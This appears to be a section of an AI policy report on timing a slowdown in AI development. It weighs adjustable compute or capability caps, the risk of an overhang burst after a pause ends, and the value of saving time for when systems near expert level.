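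### When to use the time

A country that slows down alone has limited time before a rival catches up. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped completely. If the United States used that year too early, it would have little time left to slow down when agents became more dangerous.

Time gained by slowing AI development is probably more valuable later, when AI systems approach the level of top experts. Mistakes become more dangerous then, and the systems can do more of the safety research. A drawback of a fixed limit on computing power for capabilities research is that it gains most of that time earlier, while AI is weaker.

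Since nobody knows when the critical period will begin, *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* recommends limits that officials can tighten or loosen as they learn more, such as a cap on capabilities that rises at an adjustable rate. Pausing completely too early would stop AI progress at a point where safety work achieves less, and would prevent people from learning when the critical period is.

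Companies may also make up some of the lost time after a slowdown. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a limit on training leads to a later burst of progress if it ends suddenly and companies can quickly catch up to where they would have been, for example because they kept collecting chips. If a two-year slowdown ended this way and half the gain disappeared, the chance that safeguards come first would be about 43% instead of 50%.

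These are reasons to save some of the time for later, but not to do nothing until the danger is obvious. Slowing down early also lets companies improve their security before they have the models a rival government would most like to steal. The AI Futures Project's staff disagree about whether to slow AI aggressively today, but they all favour trying a moderate slowdown immediately, so that governments and companies have some practice before they need a larger one.
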